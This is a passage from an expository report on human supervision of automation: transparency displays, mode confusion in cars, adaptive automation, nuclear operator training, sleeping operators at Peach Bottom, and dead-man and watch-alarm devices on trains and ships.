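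They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong with the second kind. Its automatic function MCAS could push the nose down in response to readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The developers' correspondence with the regulator shows that they deliberately designed MCAS to work without pilots noticing. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings activated it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

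Hiding automation is sometimes reasonable. A crew that had to follow every adjustment by every controller would have no time for anything else. Skraaning and colleagues accept that fail-safe automation could run invisibly to leave operators free for other work. But MCAS was not fail-safe. It could do serious harm when a sensor failed, and pilots who did not know what it was doing were badly placed to stop it.

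Most experiments on "seeing-into" transparency have used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which US military researchers developed. It divides what an interface should show into three levels: what the automation is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen. If the model is right, people should perform better and understand more when an interface shows more of these levels.

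Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this model, in which people supervised military systems or robots. In two experiments that Wright and co-workers reported in 2015, performance on a military supervision task sometimes improved with more transparency but did not rise consistently from level to level. Guznov and co-workers varied how much a robot communicated while people supervised it as it followed a path. They found large effects on some aspects of workload, none on others, and no effect on situation awareness.

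Selkowitz and co-workers did find that situation awareness improved in some of the ways the model predicts, and they found stronger evidence for its predictions about trust. Skraaning and colleagues call the effects on awareness small, but they report that transparency explains 0.6 to 0.7 of the variation, which would be a very large effect. They probably meant 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the other publications did not report on situation awareness, even though the model is named after it.

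The experiments also did not all test the same thing. Designers interpreted the model's levels differently, so one interface might present as "reasons" what another presented as "expectations". When an experiment finds no benefit, the model could be wrong or the interface could be a poor implementation of it.

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it is premature to treat the model as proven. Two of them published an article in 2019 on the benefits of transparency for human performance, so they are not against it. But results from military robots are weak evidence about reactor crews, who know their plant well and share the work of watching it.

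More transparency can also direct people's attention to the wrong place. In Qing's experiment, procedures that displayed the readings for each step left students less aware of the rest of the plant. A screen that explains one controller in detail could have the same effect. Designers therefore need to measure both what operators know about the plant and how well they understand the automation.

### Mode confusion in cars

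Mode confusion occurs when a driver thinks the car is in one mode but it is in another. For example, a car may be controlling both speed and steering when the lane markings fade and the steering assistance switches off. The car keeps its speed and a dashboard symbol changes from green to grey, but on a straight road the driver may feel no difference.

The driver may notice the error only when there is little time to correct it. At 100 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from its lane's direction drifts sideways about half a metre every second. If it started in the middle of the lane with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it would reach the edge in less than two seconds.

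Carmakers could have the car play a sound whenever it stops steering. This happens rarely enough in good conditions to justify a sound, but on a road with patchy markings the system might switch on and off every few minutes, and drivers could start to ignore the sound.

Physical controls could also show the mode. Goedicke and colleagues propose buttons and switches that move when the automation changes state. For example, a switch for steering assistance could flip to "off" by itself when the assistance stops, and a driver could feel its position without looking. They have built early prototypes but have not yet shown that the controls help people.

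Drivers might not notice the switch move. In the fuel leak Norman describes, the autopilot moved a large control wheel in front of the pilots and neither noticed. Designers would also have to avoid repeating the mistake at Three Mile Island, by making the switch respond to a measurement of whether the car is actually steering. If it instead moves when the computer sends the command to steer, it will stay "on" even if the steering motor has failed.

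### Displays of what the car detects

Some cars display a simple picture of the vehicles and lane markings they have detected, which the driver can compare with the road ahead. Without the picture, the driver could see the road but not how the car had interpreted it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the opposite problem, because their control panel showed the command sent to a relief valve but not the valve's position.

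If a motorcyclist is ahead but missing from the display, an attentive driver has reason to brake. The display cannot show that the motorcyclist is missing, because the car has not detected one. The display also does not show what the car will do next. A car may detect a stationary lorry and still fail to slow down for it, so even a complete display can be falsely reassuring.

Drivers could use the picture to learn the car's limits over many journeys. A driver who notices that motorcycles often disappear from it in heavy rain might stop using the automation in the rain. That would help the driver stay ready even without looking at the display in an emergency. But drivers who almost always see a correct picture may stop comparing it with the road.

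### Displays of uncertainty

A car can also display a confidence reading, an estimate of how well its automation can handle the driving. Norman recommended something similar in a talk on automated cars, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014). He wanted the automation to keep drivers informed about its state and, most importantly, to warn them when it was nearing its limits. A driver warned early enough can prepare to take over, but one who sees a high confidence reading may feel free to look away from the road.

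Looking away may be acceptable with conditional automation, where the driver does not have to supervise. With partial automation, the driver has to catch even the mistakes the car makes when the system's confidence rating is at its highest, and a display that encourages drivers to look away makes those mistakes more dangerous.

False alarms would also reduce the value of the display. If a car reports low confidence 20 times for every time the driver has to step in, 95 percent of its warnings will be false alarms, even if it never misses a time when the driver is needed. A designer can make warnings rarer by raising the threshold for giving them, but the car will then miss more of the times when the driver has to step in.

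### Minutes at a panel and seconds on the road

In a control room, an operator can spend several minutes studying a display, ask a colleague to check it and compare it with other instruments. The protection system keeps monitoring the reactor during that time. A driver who looks at the dashboard for two seconds at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres without watching the road.

Norman draws a similar contrast between driving and aviation in *The Human Side of Automation*. Pilots in trouble are often about 10 kilometres up, so they may have several minutes before hitting the ground, and they practise for emergencies in simulators. A driver has one or two seconds to respond and little or no such training. A display that takes two seconds to read would use all of that time.

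Extra time helps only if people also have the right information and know how to interpret it. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still misread the plant's condition. But in many faults, a plant's designers can count on operators having time to consult a display, while a carmaker has to assume that the driver often won't.

Norman recommended signals that drivers can understand without looking away, such as a vibration in the steering wheel or seat when the car leaves its lane. He also cited parking sensors, which beep faster as the car approaches an obstacle, so the driver can hear how the distance is changing. A single warning tone cannot convey this. He warned that too many signals could be worse than too few, because they annoy and distract people.

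By 2014 Norman no longer relied on feedback alone. He wanted drivers to keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car worked out how much to steer, brake and accelerate. This is much closer to the argument for leaving part of the work to people. However, *The Human Side of Automation* gives no experimental results for such a car, and choosing a speed or a turn would not necessarily make a driver look for a motorcyclist in the next two seconds.

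Displays are more useful to drivers for problems that the car can predict well in advance. If the car can predict that its automation will not work beyond the next junction, it can warn the driver a minute before, and a brief glance or a spoken message will be enough. If it misclassifies a lorry as open road, the only sign on the display will be that the lorry is missing, and the driver will have to notice the lorry through the windscreen.

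## Practice by hand and staged faults

A display helps only if supervisors look at it and know how to respond. Having them occasionally do the machine's job, or staging a fault to see whether they catch it, can help with both. Such practice may restore attention now and preserve skill for later, two benefits that are easy to confuse.

Controlling the feedwater by hand for ten minutes at 3 a.m. requires an operator to watch the water level, so she will probably be more alert for a while, but ten minutes may add little to her skill. Spending a day on feedwater failures in a simulator maintains her skill, but it will not keep her awake on a night shift three weeks later.

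### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people better at noticing when automation fails. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while watching for failures in the automation that monitored the engines.

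In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group left the task to the automation throughout.

All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. Both groups that had the ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterward. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), puts the improvement at about 66 percent. This took little manual work, since the automation still did the engine task for at least 80 of the 90 minutes.

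It is less clear why the manual spell helped. It may have broken the monotony, like Mackworth's telephone message. Participants may also have learned what the engine readings should look like, and that knowledge could last longer than a gain in alertness. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through a shift.

The participants were not professionals, and O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether changing the automation in this way helps people manage its failures. The result is promising, but it is weak evidence for redesigning a control room.

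### Switching too often

If ten minutes of manual control helps, designers might want to switch between automatic and manual control more often. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) found no drop in performance after 24 people who were not pilots returned to manual control. But most early studies left the automation on or off for at least ten minutes at a time, so they did not test faster switching.

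Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested much shorter cycles with six pilots in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*. The pilots used a flight stick to keep a moving cursor on a target while managing fuel and watching lights and gauges. The cursor task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

To the researchers' surprise, the pilots tracked best with 15-second cycles. They seem to have done so by working harder, since they also reported more time pressure (p = 0.06) and mental effort (p = 0.08) with these cycles, although neither difference was quite statistically significant.

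The manual and automated spells were equally long, so the better tracking may be due more to the short manual spells than to the automation. Cycle length made no difference in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. Errors built up later, and pilots with 15-second cycles handed the task back before then.

Three of the five pilots who completed a questionnaire afterwards said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over. Scallen and colleagues recommended a minimum time between switches. Without one, a machine that takes over when a pilot is overloaded could return control as soon as the pilot recovers, overload the pilot again and keep switching.

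### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts, during operation, how much of the work the machine does. In principle, it can take on more work when operators are overloaded and return some when they have too little to do. The designer has to decide what triggers the change.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's command | An operator hands a sequence to the computer | Adds work when the operator may already be busy |
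| The operator's performance | The machine helps when errors increase | Performance has to get worse first |
| The operator's condition | Brain activity suggests a high workload | The signals are noisy and change quickly |
| The plant's state, or an event | A reactor trip changes how alarms behave | Shows only indirectly how the operator is coping |

A designer can also combine triggers, so that one compensates for another's weaknesses. O'Hara and Higgins found some support for this, but not enough to recommend a particular combination.

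In the experiments reviewed, adaptive automation generally improved performance, though its effects on workload and situation awareness varied. Many of the experiments compared it only with manual work, so the benefit could have come from having any automation. A few made a fairer comparison. In one, students did a tracking task and received help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. They performed better than students who got help on the same schedule regardless of their own workload, which suggests that the timing mattered.

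Most of this research, however, is about relieving people who have too much to do. Supervisors of reliable automation usually have too little to do, so the useful change is to give them back some of the work. There is much less evidence for doing this, and it depends heavily on the 1996 experiment.

Switching automation on or off can also disrupt people's work. In another experiment that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed, students played the video game Tetris while a computer aid switched on and off. Switching in either direction disrupted their thinking, but the switches followed a schedule, so they may have come at bad moments. In a study of people supervising ground robots, switching harmed their performance when they were already busy.

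### Adaptive automation in nuclear plants

O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems in nuclear plant designs, and in all of them the operators decide when to change the automation. They count the ABWR as an example because its operators can choose among three modes. The French utility EDF built a prototype that let operators choose how much of a procedure to automate, but published no experimental evaluation of it.

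Leaving the choice to operators avoids surprises, and participants in experiments generally preferred it. But it does little for an operator who has stopped paying attention, because a drowsy operator would have to notice the problem and then ask for more work.

In 2016 O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, a US company designing a plant with up to 12 small reactors. A crew of at least six licensed operators would run them all from one control room, which would require extensive automation. NuScale planned to have checkpoints during start-up, much like the ABWR's breakpoints, and to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks by hand.

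The documented purpose of this manual work was to prevent skill loss. It might also make operators more attentive, but O'Hara and Higgins do not give that as NuScale's reason. The design was unfinished at the time, so their account describes the company's intentions rather than the operation of a working plant.

A regulator would have trouble judging such a system. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes compared the NRC's review guidance with what reviewers would need to know. The guidance covers how displays should inform operators about a change in the automation, but not which triggers are suitable, how far a measurement should move before it triggers a change, how many arrangements operators can keep track of, or how long each should last.

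The guidance also leaves skill loss out of the performance measures it lists for testing a new design. Higgins and colleagues considered this an important omission for highly automated plants whose operators must take over when the automation fails. Until the NRC fills these gaps, reviewers can adapt general principles or ask the company for test results.

### Keeping skills in a simulator

Nuclear operators mostly maintain their skills away from the live plant. 10 CFR 55.59, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires every licensed operator in the United States to complete a requalification programme of no more than 24 months, then begin another. Operators must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. NRC inspectors check how well companies run the tests, and according to the agency's inspection procedure, the written examinations take place every two years.

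Operators have a strong reason to take requalification seriously because, according to the eCFR, the NRC renews a licence only if the operator has completed the programme and passed the examinations and tests.

These are minimum requirements. US crews commonly spend about one week in five or six in training, much of it in a simulator. The regulation lists tasks for operators to practise, including controlling feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown. A company can instead base its programme on an analysis of what its operators need to know.

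The Federal Register (2001) describes early doubts about simulators, at a time when few of them reproduced a specific plant. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to require simulator training and testing as part of requalification, according to the Federal Register (1994).

A simulator that behaves differently from the plant could teach operators the wrong response. Companies therefore have to test their simulators for as long as they use them and correct any discrepancies, according to the eCFR.

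The newer Part 53 rules keep the 24-month limit. According to the eCFR text, the requalification programme must ensure that operators maintain the knowledge, skills and abilities needed to protect the public. Maintaining skill is therefore a documented purpose of requalification, whereas keeping operators attentive is not a documented purpose of many plant features that might help with it.

A simulator lets crews practise accidents that no company would cause in a real plant, and an instructor can stop the exercise to discuss a mistake. But operators arrive expecting something to go wrong. A good result shows that they can handle a fault when they are looking for one, but it is weak evidence that they would notice it on a quiet night. An annual test taken just after training also shows little about how much skill remains 11 months later.

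In 2014 Casner and co-workers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had worried about both kinds of skill, but these results suggest that operators may need to practise diagnosis more than handling the controls.

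The pilots' difficulties with these thinking tasks were also related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Years of inattention may weaken the skills that depend on following what the automation is doing.

### False threats in airport screening

Airport screeners who examine X-ray images of bags have a problem similar to that of Mackworth's observers, because almost none of the bags contain a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system reveals that the weapon was false when the screener reports it, and also alerts the screener to any they miss.

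These staged threats give screeners something to find and immediate feedback. They also let an airport measure performance during real work, which is nearly impossible with real bombs because there are so few. In 2007 Schwaninger and co-workers used staged threats to show that a computer-based training programme had improved screeners' detection on the job.

Laboratory research helps explain why this could work. Wolfe and co-workers reported in 2007 that people searching images missed far more targets when only 1 or 2 percent of the images contained one than when half did. People could still tell targets from other items as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people remain more willing to report targets when they became rare again.

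This suggests that the spacing of false threats matters. If the software puts a false weapon in 20 of the 1,000 bags a screener sees, threats appear in 2 percent of bags, which is still within the range in which Wolfe's participants missed many targets. Showing the false threats in a concentrated burst might work better than spreading the same number over a shift, much as ten continuous minutes of manual control helped Parasuraman's participants.

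Screeners may also learn to recognise the software's pictures without getting better at finding real weapons. Catching more of these fake threats is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that a screener will catch a real bomb.

### Why a reactor or a car cannot copy this

Airports can stage threats because a false alarm does little harm. The software adds a weapon only to the image of a bag. When the screener stops the belt, the system reveals that the weapon was false, and the passenger may not notice.

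An operator who responds to a staged false reading in a live reactor changes the real plant. If a display falsely shows the water level falling, the operator may add water and push the real level too high. The system could reveal the test before the operator acts, but the test would then show only whether the operator noticed the reading. A false reading could also hide a real fault that occurred at the same time.

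Frequent tests would create another problem. If real faults occur at rate r and staged faults at rate s, the share of apparent faults that are real is

r / (r + s)

With one real fault a year and one staged fault a week, about 2 percent of faults would be real, and operators could start to assume that any fault was a test. A screener faces less of this risk because the right response to a false weapon and a real one begins the same way and takes only a few seconds.

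Faults are even harder to stage safely in cars. A deliberate steering error still sends the car off course, and a driver who brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. A carmaker could show a harmless symbol on the dashboard and ask the driver to respond, but that would reward looking at the dashboard instead of the road.

### Returning control to the driver

A car can hand driving back to the driver without staging a fault. Cabrall and colleagues class this handover as a way to reduce the amount of supervision. In 2014 Merat and co-workers tested two versions in a driving simulator. One switched the automation off at regular intervals, and the other switched it off when drivers looked away from the road for too long.

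Drivers did better when the car returned control on a regular schedule than when it did so because they had looked away. With the regular schedule, they looked at the road more steadily after taking over, and after about ten seconds their steering was also more stable. After the unscheduled handovers, their gaze remained erratic for some time.

Drivers on the schedule could prepare for a handover, while the gaze-based system handed over control when drivers were least ready. The comparison therefore does not show that a schedule keeps drivers more attentive before a handover. That timing is also a practical problem with using gaze this way, because a car that detects a distracted driver should get the driver's attention before it stops steering.

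With either version, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. Merat and co-workers did not consider regular handovers a practical way to keep drivers involved.

A simple calculation shows how safe handovers would have to be. Suppose there are n scheduled handovers for every dangerous failure of the automation, and that the practice raises the driver's chance of catching the failure by Δ. If every missed failure causes a crash, the handovers prevent more crashes than they cause only if

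risk of a crash per handover < Δ / n

For example, suppose the car returns control once an hour, the automation fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and practice raises the chance that the driver catches a failure from 70 to 90 percent. For the practice to reduce overall risk, the risk per handover has to be below 0.2/1,000, or one in 5,000. The more reliable the automation, the safer each handover has to be. The calculation leaves out any extra risk while the person is driving by hand.

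A nuclear plant can make its handovers safer because the crew can choose a quiet time, a colleague can watch, and the protection system remains active. A driver may have to take over in whatever traffic there is.

### Training drivers

Teaching owners about their cars avoids the risk of extra handovers. In a 2019 simulator study, Forster and co-workers found that people who studied an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial understood the automation better and used it more successfully than people who received only general information. This helps new owners, but knowing how the system works does not ensure that a driver will still be watching it after an hour on an empty motorway.

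Owners also cannot memorise every situation that the system might fail to handle. DeGuzman and Donmez compared training about a system's limitations with training about the driver's responsibilities, and argued in 2022 that drivers do not need to learn every limitation. Training about responsibilities is easier to remember, but it again relies on drivers to do what they have been told, which did not work with Mackworth's observers.

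It is much less clear whether partial automation erodes driving skill over several years. Most evidence about skill loss comes from other kinds of work, including medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and co-workers studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards.

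The study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres could explain some of the decline. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when the AI was off. Doctors who have lost skill need practice, but those who are less attentive may instead need a reason to look harder.

Drivers who use automation only on motorways still steer and brake by hand in town, so those skills may fade slowly. But driving in town gives them no practice at noticing and correcting the automation's mistakes at 110 km/h. They could practise this in a simulator, as reactor operators do, though an ordinary driving licence does not require it.

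## Checks that operators are awake and at their posts

Simulator training doesn't stop an operator from falling asleep on a night shift, so nuclear plants, railways and ships also check whether the person in charge is present and awake. Unlike manual tasks or hold points, these checks don't give the person more of the operating work. Nuclear plants rely mostly on rules about crews, conduct and working hours. Trains and ships, which often have only one person at the controls, also use devices that brake the train or call the ship's captain if nobody responds.

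### Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that people had seen operators asleep in the control room of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) told other plants that investigators had found that control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to their work. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine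 of $1.25 Million* reported an NRC official's testimony that the superintendent of one shift and most of its operators had once been asleep at the same time.

An earlier warning came on a night shift in June 1985, when an NRC inspector saw an operator at the Unit 3 panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been trying to make the inspector think he was asleep. Thomas Murley, head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, described the incident to members of Congress in 1988. A memo in the same NRC file, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987), records a third-hand, unproven claim that an operator twice had to wake an inspector.

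The NRC acted before an accident happened. Murley testified that the company's managers and its independent quality assurance programme had both failed to find and fix the problem. The NRC therefore had no reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and it judged continued operation an immediate threat to the public.

The company replaced the whole chain of operations managers at the plant and put a shift manager with a degree and an operator's licence in charge of each shift. A 1989 memo filed with Stello's paper lists further changes, including promotion by performance instead of seniority, regular appraisals and stricter entry requirements for new operators. The company planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

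The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that these were the agency's first civil penalties against individual operators. Two years after the shutdown, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

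The evidence that monotonous supervision led operators to sleep at Peach Bottom is thin. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes a deliberate practice of sleeping on duty that managers tolerated, which the vigilance decrement does not explain. The NRC blamed poor management, including inadequate staffing, excessive overtime and shift work that offered no career path. The documents do not cover whether operators slept partly because a steady plant gave them so little to do.

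The Peach Bottom case is evidence of how checks can fail. Supervisors were supposed to notice sleeping operators, and managers were supposed to notice sleeping supervisors, but both groups either joined in or let it continue. In February 2008 the NRC issued its second-lowest grade of finding against the plant's new operator, Exelon, because security officers there had also been inattentive.

### Who has to be in the control room

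In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses* (10 CFR 50.54) sets the basic staffing rules for nuclear plants. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Paragraph (m) requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever the unit is in any mode except cold shutdown or refuelling, and sets a minimum crew, part of which appears below.

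| Plant | Senior operators per shift | Operators per shift |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, operating | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors with one control room, both operating | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors with two control rooms, both operating | 3 | 4 |
| One reactor, shut down | 1 | 1 |

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the rules required an operator at the controls, but the senior operator only had to be at the plant or on call, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. In 1980 the NRC began requiring a senior operator in the control room and a second one at the site, so that the shift supervisor could walk around the plant while a senior operator stayed in the control room.

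The documented purpose of the minimum crew is to have enough licensed people to respond to normal and emergency conditions. Attentiveness was a separate concern, and operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty even though the crew table had applied since January 1984. According to the NRC, Part 53, the newer framework for advanced reactors, replaces the fixed table with a staffing plan suited to the plant's design and the operators' workload.

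Regulatory Guide 1.114 advises that the operator at the controls stay where he can see and reach the main panels and not leave until a qualified person takes over. The NRC cites the guide for the principle that this operator must be alert and attend to the plant's condition at all times. After Peach Bottom, the NRC repeated that plants must prohibit distractions such as television, games and reading unrelated to the job.

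It is unrealistic to expect people to be attentive "at all times". Mackworth's observers began to miss signals within half an hour, and urging people to be especially attentive did not help. The ban on distractions such as video games removes one cause of inattention, but it may also make a quiet night more monotonous, so plants still have to give operators something useful to do.

### Limits on working hours

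A tired operator may be awake and still perform badly. In an early notice about overtime, the NRC cited studies in which tired people detected fewer visual signals, took longer to decide and made more errors. Some also developed their own standards for which signals mattered, and ignored more signals as they grew more tired. This resembles adopting a stricter criterion in signal detection theory, which is one explanation for the vigilance decrement.

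US rules in 10 CFR Part 26 now limit covered workers, including control-room operators, to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days. They normally require a 10-hour break between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days, and they control average hours or days off over longer periods. The NRC allows waivers under specified conditions. It based the limits on guidelines from 1982, which already existed when Peach Bottom's managers failed to control overtime.

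The documented purpose of these limits is to reduce fatigue, but an operator who has slept badly at home can still arrive exhausted for a shift that complies with them. Part 26 therefore also provides for fatigue assessments when someone appears impaired.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to let plants conduct more of these assessments by video. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a trained person would still have to be with the worker, because an assessor watching by video could miss some physical signs. The proposal would also let plants use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside events forced staff to stay on site.

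### Colleagues, rounds and logs

A second person can wake a sleeping colleague, but the value of this check depends on whether they tend to fall asleep at the same time. Suppose each of two operators is inattentive for a fraction p of the shift, and ρ is the correlation between their lapses. The share of the shift in which both are inattentive is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each of two operators is inattentive for 5 percent of a shift and their lapses are independent, both are inattentive at once for 0.25 percent of it. If the correlation between their lapses is 0.5, that share rises to about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times as much. Lapses are unlikely to be independent, because operators on the same night shift work the same hours in the same quiet plant, often on the same rota, and at Peach Bottom it was also customary to sleep on duty.

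Colleagues can check whether an operator has been following the plant, as well as whether he or she is awake, by asking questions such as why a temperature has risen. The NRC expects a formal handover at each shift change to ensure that the new crew knows the plant's status. The handover works as a check only if the person taking over asks questions instead of signing a form.

On rounds, staff walk through the plant, inspect equipment and write down readings. Rounds get people moving and may reveal a leak or an odd noise that no instrument measures. A completed log is also meant to show that someone was there, but in 1992 the NRC warned plants that some workers had recorded rounds they never made. Plants could detect false entries by comparing the logs with electronic door records.

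Control-room logs are weaker evidence of attention, because an entry may show little except that someone was awake to write it. Asking the operator to explain a change since the last entry would show more, but a supervisor would have to read the answers.

### Dead-man controls and vigilance devices on trains

A train driver often works alone in the cab. With a dead-man control, the driver has to keep pressing a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if the pressure stops, usually after a short delay. This works if the driver collapses away from the control or walks off.

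A dead man's pedal, which is meant to brake a train if the driver stops holding it in position, may not work if the driver collapses onto it. In January 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack. The official inquiry found that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal down. The train reached a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and derailed, killing him and six passengers. The train's guard had an emergency brake but did not stop the train.

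A timed vigilance device requires repeated action instead of constant pressure. German trains commonly have one called the Sifa, on which the driver holds down a pedal and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver does not, the device escalates:

1. After 30 seconds, a light comes on.
2. After another 2.5 seconds, an alarm sounds.
3. After a further 2.5 seconds, the emergency brakes apply.

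A train at 160 km/h covers about 1.6 kilometres in those 35 seconds, before it even begins to brake. US rules for newer locomotives deal with speed by shortening the interval as the train goes faster:

interval in seconds = 2,400 / speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph, the next warning comes 40 seconds after a reset. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in that interval, and the distance is the same at any speed. On many locomotives, other actions such as moving the throttle also reset the timer, so the device interrupts a busy driver less often.

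Even a well-timed device can miss a short lapse. Suppose warnings start T seconds after the last reset, the brakes apply w seconds after that, and the driver normally responds as soon as the light comes on. If the driver then becomes unresponsive for L seconds, starting at a random moment, the chance that the brakes apply is

(L − w) / T

for lapses between w and T + w seconds long. With the German timings, a 10-second lapse triggers the brakes only about one time in six, even if the alarm does not wake the driver. In those 10 seconds, a train at 100 km/h travels nearly 280 metres. The device is much better at stopping a train whose driver has lost consciousness than at catching a driver who nods off for a moment.

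### The bridge watch alarm

On a ship, the officer on watch may be alone on the bridge at night while an autopilot steers. Many ships must therefore carry a bridge navigational watch alarm. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 performance standard, the officer has to reset it at intervals that the ship can set between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer does not reset it, the alarm escalates:

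1. A light flashes on the bridge.
2. After 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there.
3. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer is.
4. After a further 90 seconds, it sounds where other crew members can hear it and come to help. Large ships can extend this delay to three minutes.

If the operator doesn't respond, the railway device eventually brakes the train, while the ship's alarm calls someone else. A large ship takes a long time to stop and may drift into danger once it has, so the captain has to decide what to do. The longer intervals suit the open sea, where hazards usually develop slowly, but 12 minutes is too long near rocks because a ship at 15 knots travels three nautical miles in that time.

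The standard requires the reset buttons to be placed where the officer can keep a proper lookout, and holding a button down must not prolong the interval. But the system works only if the officer leaves it on. In 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off north-east England after its chief officer fell asleep alone on the bridge. British investigators found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm.

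### Responding without attending

A person can pass any of these checks while thinking about something else. In November 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a curve with a 20 km/h limit at about 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven passengers. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness of the driving task during a period of low workload, possibly because of a microsleep (sleep lasting a few seconds). The tram had a dead-man control, but he kept enough pressure on it to stop it from applying the brakes.

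The investigators could not be certain what had happened in the driver's mind, but the weakness of the control is clear regardless. The tram entered the curve at more than three times the speed limit, and the control received the same signal from the driver's hand as it would have if he had been watching the track.

Pressing a button in response to a warning is more deliberate, but it does not show that the person has understood the warning. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab when a train approaches a signal that is not green, and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button. The horn is the same for caution and red signals, and drivers on busy lines pass caution signals constantly. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a driver cancelled the horn at a red signal and continued into the path of an express train. The collision killed 31 people.

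Habit may have contributed, but the case does not prove it. The public inquiry thought the driver had probably misread the signal, which was hard to see in low sunlight. He may have pressed the button consciously, believing he could proceed. In either case, his response cancelled the automatic braking when he most needed it.

Requiring a harder response, such as identifying the last signal, could help because a drowsy driver could not answer correctly by reflex. But the question would also distract the driver from the track, and a driver who knew the last signal might still miss the next one.

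### Presence, engagement or readiness

Most of these checks show only that the person is present, not that they are engaged in the task or ready to intervene, and some do not fully show even that.

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Minimum crew | Presence on the roster, but not that anyone is awake |
| Working-hour limits | None of the three directly, though rested people are more likely to stay awake |
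| An attentive colleague | Presence, and some engagement and readiness if the colleague asks about the plant |
| Formal handover | Presence, and the knowledge part of readiness at that moment |
| Rounds and logs | Presence when each reading is taken, if the record is honest |
| Dead-man control | Pressure on a control, which usually means presence |
| Timed vigilance device | Presence at each response |
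| Bridge watch alarm | Presence at each reset, several minutes apart |

These checks don't test whether a person can control the machine by hand. Nuclear plants test that separately, through licensing examinations and requalification in a simulator. A driver who answers a vigilance device perfectly for eight hours may still be unable to handle a brake failure.

### The driver alone in a car

A private car lacks most of the human checks found in a control room. There may be no passenger, or the passenger may be asleep, too young to drive or unaware that the automation needs watching. Nobody supervises the journey or asks at the start whether the driver has slept. Many countries limit the hours of professional lorry and bus drivers, but a private driver can usually set off legally on a six-hour trip after a night shift.

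An ordinary driving licence is also little evidence that someone can supervise a particular system. In the United States, *Conditions of licenses* (10 CFR 55.53) limits each reactor operator's licence to one facility and to the controls named in the licence. Operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. After a lapse, they must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under supervision before they can resume their duties alone. By contrast, a driver can rent a car with unfamiliar automation and start using that automation on a motorway straight away.

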